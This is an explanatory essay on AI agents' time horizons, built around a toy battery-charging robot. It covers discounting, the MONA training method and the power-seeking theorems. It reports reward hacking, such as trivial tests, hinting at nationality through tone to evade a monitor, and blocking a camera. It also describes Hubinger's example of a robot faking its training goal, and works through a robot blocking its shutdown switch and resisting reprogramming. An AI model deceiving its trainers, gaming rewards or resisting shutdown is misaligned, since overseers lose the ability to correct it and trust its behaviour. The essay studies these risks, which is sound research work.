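Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a learner could come to favour later rewards even when its own algorithm ignored them. They studied systems that improve their scores by changing the situations they will face. A news recommender, for instance, might predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Designers might hope to prevent this by making a learner myopic, so that it considers only the immediate reward.

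Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step, but cooperating raises the reward on the next step by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, while one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so a properly myopic learner should defect.

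The basic learning algorithm defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still maximised its immediate reward, but selection favoured agents whose earlier choices had left them in a good position. Similarly, in a prediction task, the learners predicted one number less accurately because doing so made another number easier to predict later.

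Some agents cooperated without any selection process. The researchers gave 30 agents a discount factor of 0 and trained them with Q-learning, which in this version keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. Ten of them learned to cooperate most of the time. If an agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous step, defecting would average 0 points and cooperating −½. But an agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. The average for cooperating therefore includes the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step. The result depended on the researchers starting each agent with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation as its previous action. Without this, every agent learned to defect.

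Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner through several copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates in one copy has usually moved to another by the time the benefit arrives, so a different learner receives it. In most tests with population-based training, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic algorithm, although it remained as high as 20 percent in one setting with a small population. With context swapping, no Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating.

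The remedy, context swapping, did not work in a simulated news service. The simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased readers' interest in that type, and readers visited more often if the top article interested them. The researchers trained the recommender only to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also made the readership and its interests change faster. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation. The extra change from population-based training appeared only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping failed because the copies of the news service grew different from one another, so the best recommendation in one might be wrong in another.

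These were small experiments with simple learners, but they showed that setting a discount factor to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Later researchers studied similar problems under the name "user tampering". *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites work on recommender systems by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), and work by Williams and colleagues (2024) on manipulation by language models trained on user feedback.

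### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

Myopia can make an agent less effective. If the robot considered only its next point, it would always work until its battery ran out and earn 3 points instead of 9 over 12 steps. Farquhar and colleagues propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to keep learners myopic without making them incompetent. MONA rewards each action when it is taken, partly for its immediate result and partly for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Training does not pass later rewards back to earlier actions.

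For example, suppose the robot has 1 unit of charge and three steps left. The overseer estimates that a full battery will be worth 2 points over the remaining two steps and an empty one nothing. WORK now scores 1 + 0 and CHARGE scores 0 + 2, so the myopic robot charges. It makes the same choice as a robot using backward induction, but the overseer looks ahead instead of the robot. If the overseer had valued a full battery at only half a point, the robot would have worked and then stopped.

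This arrangement is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, such as weakening a test and exploiting it later. An overseer may not recognise such a plan as harmful, but under MONA the first step earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is useful. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

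In a programming task, a language model wrote ten tests and then code that had to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

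In another task, a language model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then used the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model gained 1 point for matching the rewarded decision and lost 1 point otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points. The model given ordinary training scored higher by learning to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for some applicants, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model averaged about 0.4 points, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

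The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. The agent blocked the camera more often when the researchers let it plan further ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the original researchers released. Ordinary training produced reward hacking 91.5 percent of the time, while MONA produced reward hacking 0 percent of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time.

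That result used ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already solved the task correctly. Heath replaced it with approval from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. In the best run the agent still did no reward hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so lack of training may explain most of the failure. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, because the agent had barely learned the task.

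MONA has other limits. It does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers. A model can also still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. And because the overseer has to understand why each action is useful, MONA rules out some good plans along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct in other ways.

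The source of the approval also matters. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on the outcome when a separate, fixed model made a decision from the summary. The model being trained learned to influence that decision through the tone of its summaries, and the discrimination returned. Each update still covered only one step, but the approval made the reward depend on the outcome of the next step.

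### What goal an episodic optimiser has

An observer can reasonably say that the episodic robot's goal is to earn as many points as possible before the episode ends. Whether another episode follows makes no difference to the robot. That goal explains why it charges with three steps left and drains its battery at the end. It protects its battery only while it can still use the charge to earn points, so an observer who watched only the middle of the episode might wrongly conclude that it aims to stay in operation.

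An optimiser that cares about only one episode may still benefit from making that episode longer. Suppose the robot has 3 units of charge and three steps left, and it can spend one step pressing a button. If the button starts a new episode with a separate score, the robot will ignore it, because pressing it would reduce the points it can still earn in the current episode from 3 to 2. If the button instead adds three steps to the current episode, the robot will press it, because it will then have five steps left and can earn 4 points.

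Carlsmith argues that models seeking reward only within an episode are less dangerous than models with longer-term goals. If AI systems could not seize power for at least six months, a model whose episode ends sooner would have no incentive to help them. It might report their plans if that earned it reward before the episode ended. Carlsmith acknowledges that this argument weakens as episodes get longer, and that designers can extend an episode by accident. If they sometimes change the rewards for past episodes, a model might learn to protect its recorded score from later changes. It would then have a reason to gain and keep control for as long as the record exists.

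A system may also learn a goal that isn't limited to one episode. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that runs for five episodes on a small grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. Training covers only the first two episodes, and after each one it changes the robot's goal to A if the robot went to B. If the robot's goal concerns only the current episode, it goes straight to B, because a later change to its goal doesn't affect that episode. If its goal is to reach B in as many episodes as possible and it knows how training works, it goes to A in both training episodes, exactly as a robot whose goal is A would, and then to B in the other three. If it went to B in the first episode, training would change its goal to A and it would reach B only once.

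## Discounted optimisation over time

Backward induction needs a last step to start from, and a robot whose job has no end date doesn't have one. A discounted optimiser instead maximises the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards to come, each weighted by the discount factor γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discounted sum is finite if γ is below 1 and rewards cannot grow without limit. For example, a reward of one point at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points if γ is 0.9.

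### The robot's last unit of charge

All the terms after r₀ add up to γ times the return that starts at the next step. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, therefore defines the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = the maximum, over the available actions a, of r(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here s is the present state, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a, and s′ is the next state. If the next state depends on chance, the equation uses the average of V over the possible next states.

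Suppose the robot has 1 unit of charge. WORK earns 1 point and stops it permanently, so that option is worth exactly 1. If it charges instead, it earns nothing on this step and 1 point on each of the next two, and is then back at 1 unit with the same choice to make. If it always charges at that point, the value V of charging satisfies V = γ + γ² + γ³V, which gives

V = (γ + γ²)/(1 − γ³)

This exceeds 1 when γ + γ² + γ³ is greater than 1, which happens once γ passes about 0.544.

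| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Value of charging and carrying on | Choice with 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.857 | WORK |
| 0.544 | 2.2 | 1.00 | Either |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.22 | CHARGE |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.31 | CHARGE |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66.3 | CHARGE |

At γ = 0.5 the robot could do slightly better by charging once, working three times and stopping. This is worth 0.875, still less than the 1 point it gets by working now. The threshold doesn't change, because charging once and then running flat is worth exactly γ + γ² + γ³.

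Above the threshold, the best policy is to CHARGE at 1 unit and WORK at 2 or 3, as the robot with the red light does. The discounted optimiser's policy needs only three entries, compared with 36 for the episodic optimiser, because it faces the same future whenever it has a given charge.

The optimiser and the rule-based robot behave differently when the facts change. If a new charger takes three steps to fill the battery, the rule-based robot will use it just as before. For the optimiser, charging is now the better choice only if γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ exceeds 1, which requires a γ above about 0.755. An optimiser with γ = 0.7 would therefore recharge with the fast charger but let its battery run out with the slow one.

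### How a late reward reaches an early choice

The robot can solve the Bellman equation directly only if it knows what each action does. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns the values from experience instead. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state and adjusts that number every time it takes the action:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

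The bracket compares the old estimate with a new one, which is the reward the robot has just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. If γ is 0, the next state does not affect the update, as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

Each update passes value back by one step. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 1 and every entry starts at 0 except WORK at 1 unit, which has a value of 1 that the robot learned when it once ran its battery flat. Its operator repeatedly takes it through the cycle of charging at 1 unit, working at 3 units and working at 2 units.

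| Time round the cycle | CHARGE at 1 unit | WORK at 3 units | WORK at 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2nd | 0.9 | 2.71 | 1.9 |
| 3rd | 2.44 | 2.71 | 3.20 |
| Eventually | 6.31 | 7.01 | 6.68 |

When the robot first charges, it has no record of the value of a full battery, so charging gains no value. The second time, charging gains part of the value of working at 3 units, and the third time it also gains part of the value of what follows. The program does not store the sequence of events or trace a reward back to its cause.

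After the second time round, the estimated value of charging is still only 0.9, against 1 for working. If the robot had always taken the action with the higher estimate, its battery would have run flat before it learned what charging was worth. Such learners therefore have to try actions that look worse. The proof in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) that the estimates converge on the true values requires the learner to keep sampling every action in every state and to store a separate value for each state-action pair. Practical systems often break the last condition by using a neural network instead of a table of separate values. In *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, Regehr and Ayoub (2021) note that variants of Q-learning were used to achieve several of reinforcement learning's best-known results, including the deep Q-network that played Atari games at a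 superhuman level.

A robot that keeps learning also stops trying to use the dead charger, though slowly, whereas the rule-based robot would keep trying for ever. If charging leaves the learning robot at 1 unit with no reward, each failed attempt cuts the value of CHARGE by a tenth. The value starts at 6.31 and falls below 1 after 18 attempts. The robot then uses its last unit to gain one more point.

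### How far ahead a discounted optimiser looks

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is often called the effective horizon. It is the sum of all the discount weights, so an endless stream of equal rewards is worth as much as that many undiscounted rewards. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, but about 35 percent of the total weight falls on later steps.

Discounting can also represent the risk of dying. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that a constant γ suits an agent that has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. A reward k steps away is then weighted by γᵏ, the probability that the agent survives to collect it. Such an agent takes 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, counting the present one.

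The robot's effective discount factor is γ multiplied by its chance of surviving each step. If its γ is 0.9 and it has a 40 percent chance of being destroyed after each step, it will act as if its γ were 0.54. That is just under the threshold, so it will use up its last unit. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell whether the robot was short-sighted or in a dangerous building.

A short horizon also affects learning. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent with a constant γ has no reason to explore beyond a certain point, because the benefit of knowing more would come too late to matter much. The agent may settle permanently on the worse of two options after a run of bad luck with the better one.

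The usual alternative to discounting is to maximise average reward per step over the long run. The robot's cycle earns 2 points every 3 steps, an average of ⅔, while letting the battery run flat gives an average of 0. No threshold applies, so this robot always looks after its battery. But an average over an endless future ignores any finite delay. A robot that sat on its charger for a million steps before starting work would also average ⅔. Designers who want a far-sighted agent that acts without needless delay choose a γ slightly below 1.

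### Why a constant discount factor keeps plans stable

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether people who choose the best plan for their future will still want to follow it when the time comes, assuming they learn nothing new in the meantime. He concluded that they generally will not. The exception, which he called the harmony case, is a person who discounts all future dates at a constant rate. Such a person gives 1957 the same importance relative to 1958 whether they are deciding in 1956 or in 1957, so when 1957 arrives they still want to divide spending between the two years as planned.

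Many people don't discount in this way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then chooses $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount A is worth A/(1 + delay), produces such reversals.

Suppose an agent divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives, and can have either 6 points at one step or 10 points at the step after. Five steps before the 6 points are available, they are worth 6/6 = 1 and the 10 points are worth 10/7, or about 1.43, so the agent plans to wait for the 10. One step before, the values are 3 and about 3.33, and it still plans to wait. When the 6 points become available, they are worth 6 and the 10 points are worth 10/2 = 5, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 6.

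With a constant γ, an agent looking five steps ahead compares 6γ⁵ with 10γ⁶. Dividing both by γ⁵ leaves 6 and 10γ, the same comparison it will face when the time comes. It waits for the 10 points if γ is above 0.6 and takes the 6 points if γ is below 0.6, and its preference does not change as the choice approaches. An agent can therefore be consistent without being patient, as it would be with a γ of 0.1.

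Lattimore and Hutter's later paper shows that an agent's plans are consistent over time in every environment if and only if the weights it uses at each later time are proportional to the weights it used at the start. If weights depend only on delay, each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor γ, which gives weights of 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on. But weights can also depend on the date. An agent that counts every reward before a fixed date equally and ignores all later rewards is also consistent, so an episodic optimiser with a known end doesn't reverse its plans.

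An agent whose planning horizon moves forward with it can postpone a reward for ever. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that considers only the rewards available in the present step and the next. It can collect ½ now, ⅔ if it waits one step, ¾ if it waits two, and so on. At every step a larger reward is one step away, so it keeps waiting and collects nothing. An agent with a constant discount factor γ would eventually collect, because discounting would outweigh the shrinking gains from waiting. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same flaw in principle, but Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely does serious harm, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

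Reversals also violate the Bellman equation's assumption that the agent will later choose what it would now want itself to choose. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) points out that this assumption, known as Bellman's principle of optimality, fails under hyperbolic discounting. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated agent geometric, hyperbolic and other discount functions in turn, and reproduced several of the theoretical results in a simple environment. However, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose weights are only slightly inconsistent, for instance because of rounding errors in γ, loses only a little value by its own standards.

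Strotz describes two options for an inconsistent agent that foresees the problem. It can bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Five steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent values the 10 points at 0.43 more than the 6, so it would give up as much as 0.43 of a point at that moment to remove its later choice. Strotz says he took his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest. If the agent cannot bind itself, it can choose only among plans it will actually follow. It then counts on getting the 6 points and plans everything else around that.

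A preference reversal makes it harder to attribute a goal to an agent. The hyperbolic agent acts to secure 10 points at one time and 6 at another, and an observer has no obvious reason to call either the real goal. An agent with a constant discount factor γ ranks outcomes the same way from step to step.

### Self-preservation as a means

The robot charges only because charging leads to work, and the same reasoning extends to threats that have nothing to do with the battery.

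Suppose the robot has 3 units of charge, and an operator will switch it off after its next action unless it uses that action to block the switch. Blocking uses no charge and earns no points. WORK earns 1 point, while blocking lets the robot start its cycle one step later with a full battery, which is worth 6.31 at γ = 0.9. The choice between WORK and CHARGE on the last unit has the same values, so the threshold is the same. A robot with γ above 0.544 blocks the switch, and one with a lower γ works until the operator turns it off.

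The result depends on the reward as well as on γ. If the designers gave the robot points for every step it spent switched off, it would have less reason to resist. At γ = 0.9 and with 1 unit of charge, the break-even reward is about 0.59 of a point per step. Above that, the robot would work until its battery was empty and then stay off.

The robot may also benefit from acquiring resources. Suppose it can spend one step, earning no reward, fitting a battery that holds 4 units, so that it can work three times per charge instead of twice. The best time to do this is when it is down to 1 unit. At γ = 0.9 the upgrade raises the value of its position from 6.31 to 6.38, so it is just worth the delay. The upgrade is only worthwhile when γ is above about 0.89, so at γ = 0.8 the robot does better without it. A robot can therefore value the future enough to protect itself but not enough to acquire resources.

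In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, including improving themselves, preventing harm to themselves, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He also argues that these systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, and that only exceptional systems will want to change theirs.

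The robot can illustrate that last tendency too. If an engineer reprogrammed it to seek points for charging, it would sit on the charger and do no work. That future is worth nothing by the robot's present standard, so the robot has the same reason to prevent the reprogramming as to prevent a shutdown. This holds only if the robot scores the future by its present reward. A robot that tries to maximise whatever number it receives would have no reason to prevent reprogramming that made the points easier to get.

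Omohundro's argument is informal, and the claim that it applies to systems "of any design" is too strong. The rule-based robot protects itself only as far as its rule happens to, and an optimiser with γ = 0.5 lets its operator switch it off. The argument applies to systems that compare outcomes, give enough weight to the future, and can achieve their goals better by continuing to run than by stopping.

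### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how common this last condition is. They fixed an environment and worked out the best policy under many different rewards. In their main example, an agent's first move takes it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state, and it can never leave the one it enters. The left room has one state where the agent can stay indefinitely, and the right room has two.

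To make "most rewards" precise, Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of reshuffling those rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if it is optimal under at least as many reshufflings as the other. They define the power of a state as the average, over possible rewards, of the best return the agent could get from it. They leave out the present state's reward and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½. A state in the right room has a power of ⅔, because the agent can stay in the better of two places and the larger of two such numbers is ⅔ on average.

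The theorems differ in what they assume about γ. Under one that holds for every γ from 0 to 1, an action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal. But it applies only if those options include an exact copy, under different labels, of the options that the other action leaves, and Turner and colleagues admit that few environments are so symmetrical. It also guarantees very little when γ is 0. The agent then considers only the next state's reward, so with random rewards it is as likely to go left as right, and it chooses shutdown a third of the time.

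The result about avoiding shutdown applies to many more environments, but it assumes that the agent maximises average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Average reward depends only on where the agent ends up. In the example, the agent can stay for ever in four states, including shutdown, so at most a quarter of reshufflings give shutdown the highest of those four rewards. Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of all reshufflings favour avoiding shutdown, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to at least three-quarters. The proportion grows with the number of alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

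Turner and colleagues prove less about values of γ slightly below 1, which engineers normally use. An action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also show that gaining power isn't always optimal. In one environment, going north leads to a state with a power of ¾ and going north-east to one with ⅔, but north-east is optimal for two-thirds of random rewards.

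Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can fully observe, while trained systems are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings. They expect the main conclusions to generalise but do not claim to have proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Objections and replies

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Discussions often merge the two. As an example, he has many uses for money but would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue power may still not pursue enough to threaten humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems mostly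 concern shutdown, and that an agent could avoid shutdown to benefit people or save whales.

He also objects to counting reshuffled rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, and the number of ways to rearrange them doesn't affect what it does. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse is possible, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would multiply the rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Training might likewise make some rewards far more likely than others.

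Thorstad's Dreamland thought experiment shows that the theorems depend heavily on how the environment is modelled. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which an agent can move around freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem about keeping options open implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states was already a poor guide to what agents would choose.

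This objection is a serious problem for any prediction based only on the number of states, but it doesn't affect the robot, whose reward is known. The robot gets points only for work, so it would not enter Dreamland or switch itself off, however many states Dreamland has. Its self-preservation follows from its reward and its γ, without considering other rewards it might have had. The theorems are useful when the reward is unknown, but they are then only as reliable as the assumption that each reshuffling deserves equal weight.

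Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to similar doubts from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He drops the assumption of discounted rewards. His agents assign a utility to each final outcome and maximise expected utility. He counts one position as giving an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some further ones. A destroyed agent can bring about only the distribution that results from its doing nothing. A surviving agent can usually still get that result by doing nothing, and it has other options. Survival is therefore never worse, apart from whatever the agent must give up to secure it, and an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer it.

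Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to ½, with a ⅙ chance of each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is ½ instead of ⅓. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's preferences.

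Predictions are firmer for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Tarsney thinks the argument may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals. For instance, an agent might be averse to power itself, though he suggests that someone who knew nothing about its preferences should consider an attraction to power just as likely.

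Tarsney's reply supports the claim that survival and power are useful for most goals. Tarsney doesn't try to answer Thorstad's point that training selects among goals. How strongly an actual system tends to protect itself depends on its goals, time horizon and opportunities, so the theorems can't determine it in advance.

### Lasting goals and replaceable means

An observer can reasonably say that the robot with γ = 0.9 has a lasting goal: to keep earning points indefinitely, and sooner rather than later. This assumes that the robot uses γ when it chooses; a discount factor applied only in training might not carry over to its choices. Keeping its battery charged and its switch untouched are means to that goal. If WORK stopped earning points, a robot that knew this would be indifferent between charging and running flat, whereas a controller with a set point for its battery would still charge.

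The robot will also accept permanent shutdown for a large enough reward. Suppose someone offers it 8 points to stop permanently, and the offer is made only once and lasts one step. At γ = 0.9 its future is worth 7.01 points with a full battery and less with a partly empty one, so it accepts whatever its charge. This would surprise an observer who had watched it recharge reliably for years and concluded that it valued survival for its own sake.

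Offers like this can also reveal a robot's horizon, which its ordinary behaviour doesn't show. Robots with γ of 0.6 and 0.99 follow the same cycle, so their logs are identical and an observer can infer only that γ is above 0.544. With 1 unit of charge, however, the first robot's future is worth 1.22 points and the second's is worth 66.3, so only the first would accept 10 points to stop for good.

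## Drive-based control

An offer of points would have no effect on a purely drive-based controller, because points are not among the quantities it regulates. Once those quantities are all at their set points, it has nothing left to correct and can stop. Its behaviour before then depends on how its designer combines the drives and on how far ahead the controller looks.

### From Hull's theory to a formula

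*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) dates Clark Hull's drive reduction theory to 1943. The theory holds that a fall in drive is a central cause of learning. A thirsty rat that turns left and finds water becomes more likely to turn left the next time it is thirsty. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the theory separates needs from drives. The rat's need is its body's shortage of water, and its drive is the process that turns this shortage into motivation to find water.

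Later models of the body's self-regulation borrowed feedback from engineering, so that a deviation from a set point triggers a corrective response such as eating. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, object that these models don't explain how an animal turns "go and eat" into a strategy for finding food in an uncertain world. In their own theory, the animal learns the strategy through reinforcement learning, with a reward calculated from a drive function:

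D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the present level of one regulated quantity, and each h* is its set point. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises and how the quantities interact. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For the robot's battery alone, with n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is (3 − b)², where b is the battery's charge. The drive is 9 when the battery is empty, 4 at 1 unit, 1 at 2 units and 0 when it is full. One extra unit of charge therefore gives a reward of 5 if the battery is empty, but only 1 if it already holds 2 units. Similarly, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Larger portions are also more rewarding. When experimenters keep raising the amount of work needed for each reward, rats persist longer if the rewards are bigger.

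The same curve makes the robot avoid risk, which Yoshida and colleagues list among the general properties of these drive functions. At 1 unit of charge, a guaranteed gain of one unit is worth 3. A 50% chance of gaining two units, and otherwise nothing, is worth only 2 on average, because the second unit reduces the drive by less than the first.

If m is greater than 1 and n is greater than m, one need can also make another seem less pressing. Suppose the robot has a backlog of parts, whose set point is 0. With n = 4 and m = 2, a full recharge from 1 unit reduces the drive by 4 if there is no backlog, but by only about 1.7 if two parts are waiting. With n = 2 and m = 1, it reduces the drive by 4 in both cases.

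Many designers use a simpler formula, a weighted sum of the deviations. Moerland and colleagues note that the weights can change over time, for example to prioritise resources that have proved hard to find. They also describe an early learning agent, built by Gadanho and Hallam, with drives that had no direct counterpart in Hull's hungry animals. Its pain drive rose when it hit things, and its restlessness drive rose when it made no progress.

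### Acting before the drive rises

A controller that waits for a deviation will respond too late to some disturbances. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because the signal had come to trigger warming in advance.

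Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in a simulation. After each signal, agents could start warming themselves or do nothing, and their reward was the discounted sum of the changes in their drive over the next 24 hours. Warming led to a smaller overall deviation, so the agents gradually learned to choose it, and they overheated when the alcohol didn't come. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent maximising this discounted reward keeps its discounted deviations as small as possible.

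In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal has to estimate how much a meal will reduce its drive before it has digested the food. It bases this estimate partly on taste, and the estimate can be wrong. They suggest that very tasty food can cause overeating by making the estimate too high.

### The robot with two drives

Suppose one new part arrives at the robot's bench at the end of each step. The backlog, k, is the number of parts waiting, and its set point is 0. WORK now clears up to two parts, and both actions affect the battery as before. The robot's drive is

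D = (3 − b)² + k²

The backlog describes the robot's task, so this robot combines an external standard with an internal one that concerns its own condition. It acts to return each quantity to a set point. At each step, it predicts the drive that would follow each action and takes the action with the lower predicted drive.

| Step | Charge | Backlog | Drive after WORK | Drive after CHARGE | Choice |
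|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | WORK |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | CHARGE |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | WORK |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | CHARGE |

The robot keeps alternating, and its battery never falls below 2 units. Charging at step 2 raises its drive from 2 to 4, which counts as a negative reward, but working would have raised it to 5.

If the deliveries stop when the robot has a full battery and no backlog, its drive is 0. CHARGE keeps it at 0 and WORK would raise it to 1, so the robot stays on its charger indefinitely. The robot that earns a point every time it works has no equivalent state, because it can always earn another point.

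The weights matter as much as the set points. If the backlog is weighted double, the robot settles into WORK, WORK, CHARGE, and its log becomes indistinguishable from the rule-based robot's. If the backlog is weighted fourfold, the robot works three times in a row, empties its battery and stops permanently. The formula gives an empty battery a drive of 9, only somewhat worse than 4, and doesn't account for the fact that the robot can never recover from it.

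A heavier load has the same effect even with the original weights. If two parts arrive at each step, the robot reaches its last unit of charge with two parts waiting. Working would leave a drive of 13 and charging a drive of 16, so it works and stops permanently. It would charge instead if it compared the total drive over two steps, which is 38 if it works now and 33 if it charges and then works. A set point for the battery therefore does not guarantee that a robot will keep itself charged.

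Competing drives can also interrupt a useless action. The rule-based robot with a dead charger kept trying to charge forever. With the original weights and deliveries, the robot with two drives works once, tries to charge, works again, tries to charge twice more, and then uses its last unit of charge to work. It leaves the charger each time because the backlog has grown too large, not because it has learned that the charger is dead.

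### Strongest drive or compromise

Instead of adding the drives together, a controller can let the strongest one take control. It calculates a strength for each drive, picks the highest and chooses the action that suits that drive best. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, shows why this can make an animal dither. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty, halfway between food and water, might go to the food and eat a little, which makes thirst its strongest drive. It would then walk to the water and drink a little, which makes hunger the strongest again, and it would end up spending far more time walking than eating or drinking.

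The robot avoids losing time to walking only because its charger is next to its bench. If they were five steps apart, a robot that alternated between them would spend 10 of every 12 steps walking.

Tyrrell addressed this by letting external cues strengthen a drive. He considered adding the deficit to the cue, but an animal that had drunk its fill would then still be drawn to any water it saw. Multiplying them would leave an animal dying of thirst with no drive to look for water if it couldn't see or remember any. He therefore set the drive's strength to the deficit plus the deficit multiplied by the cue.

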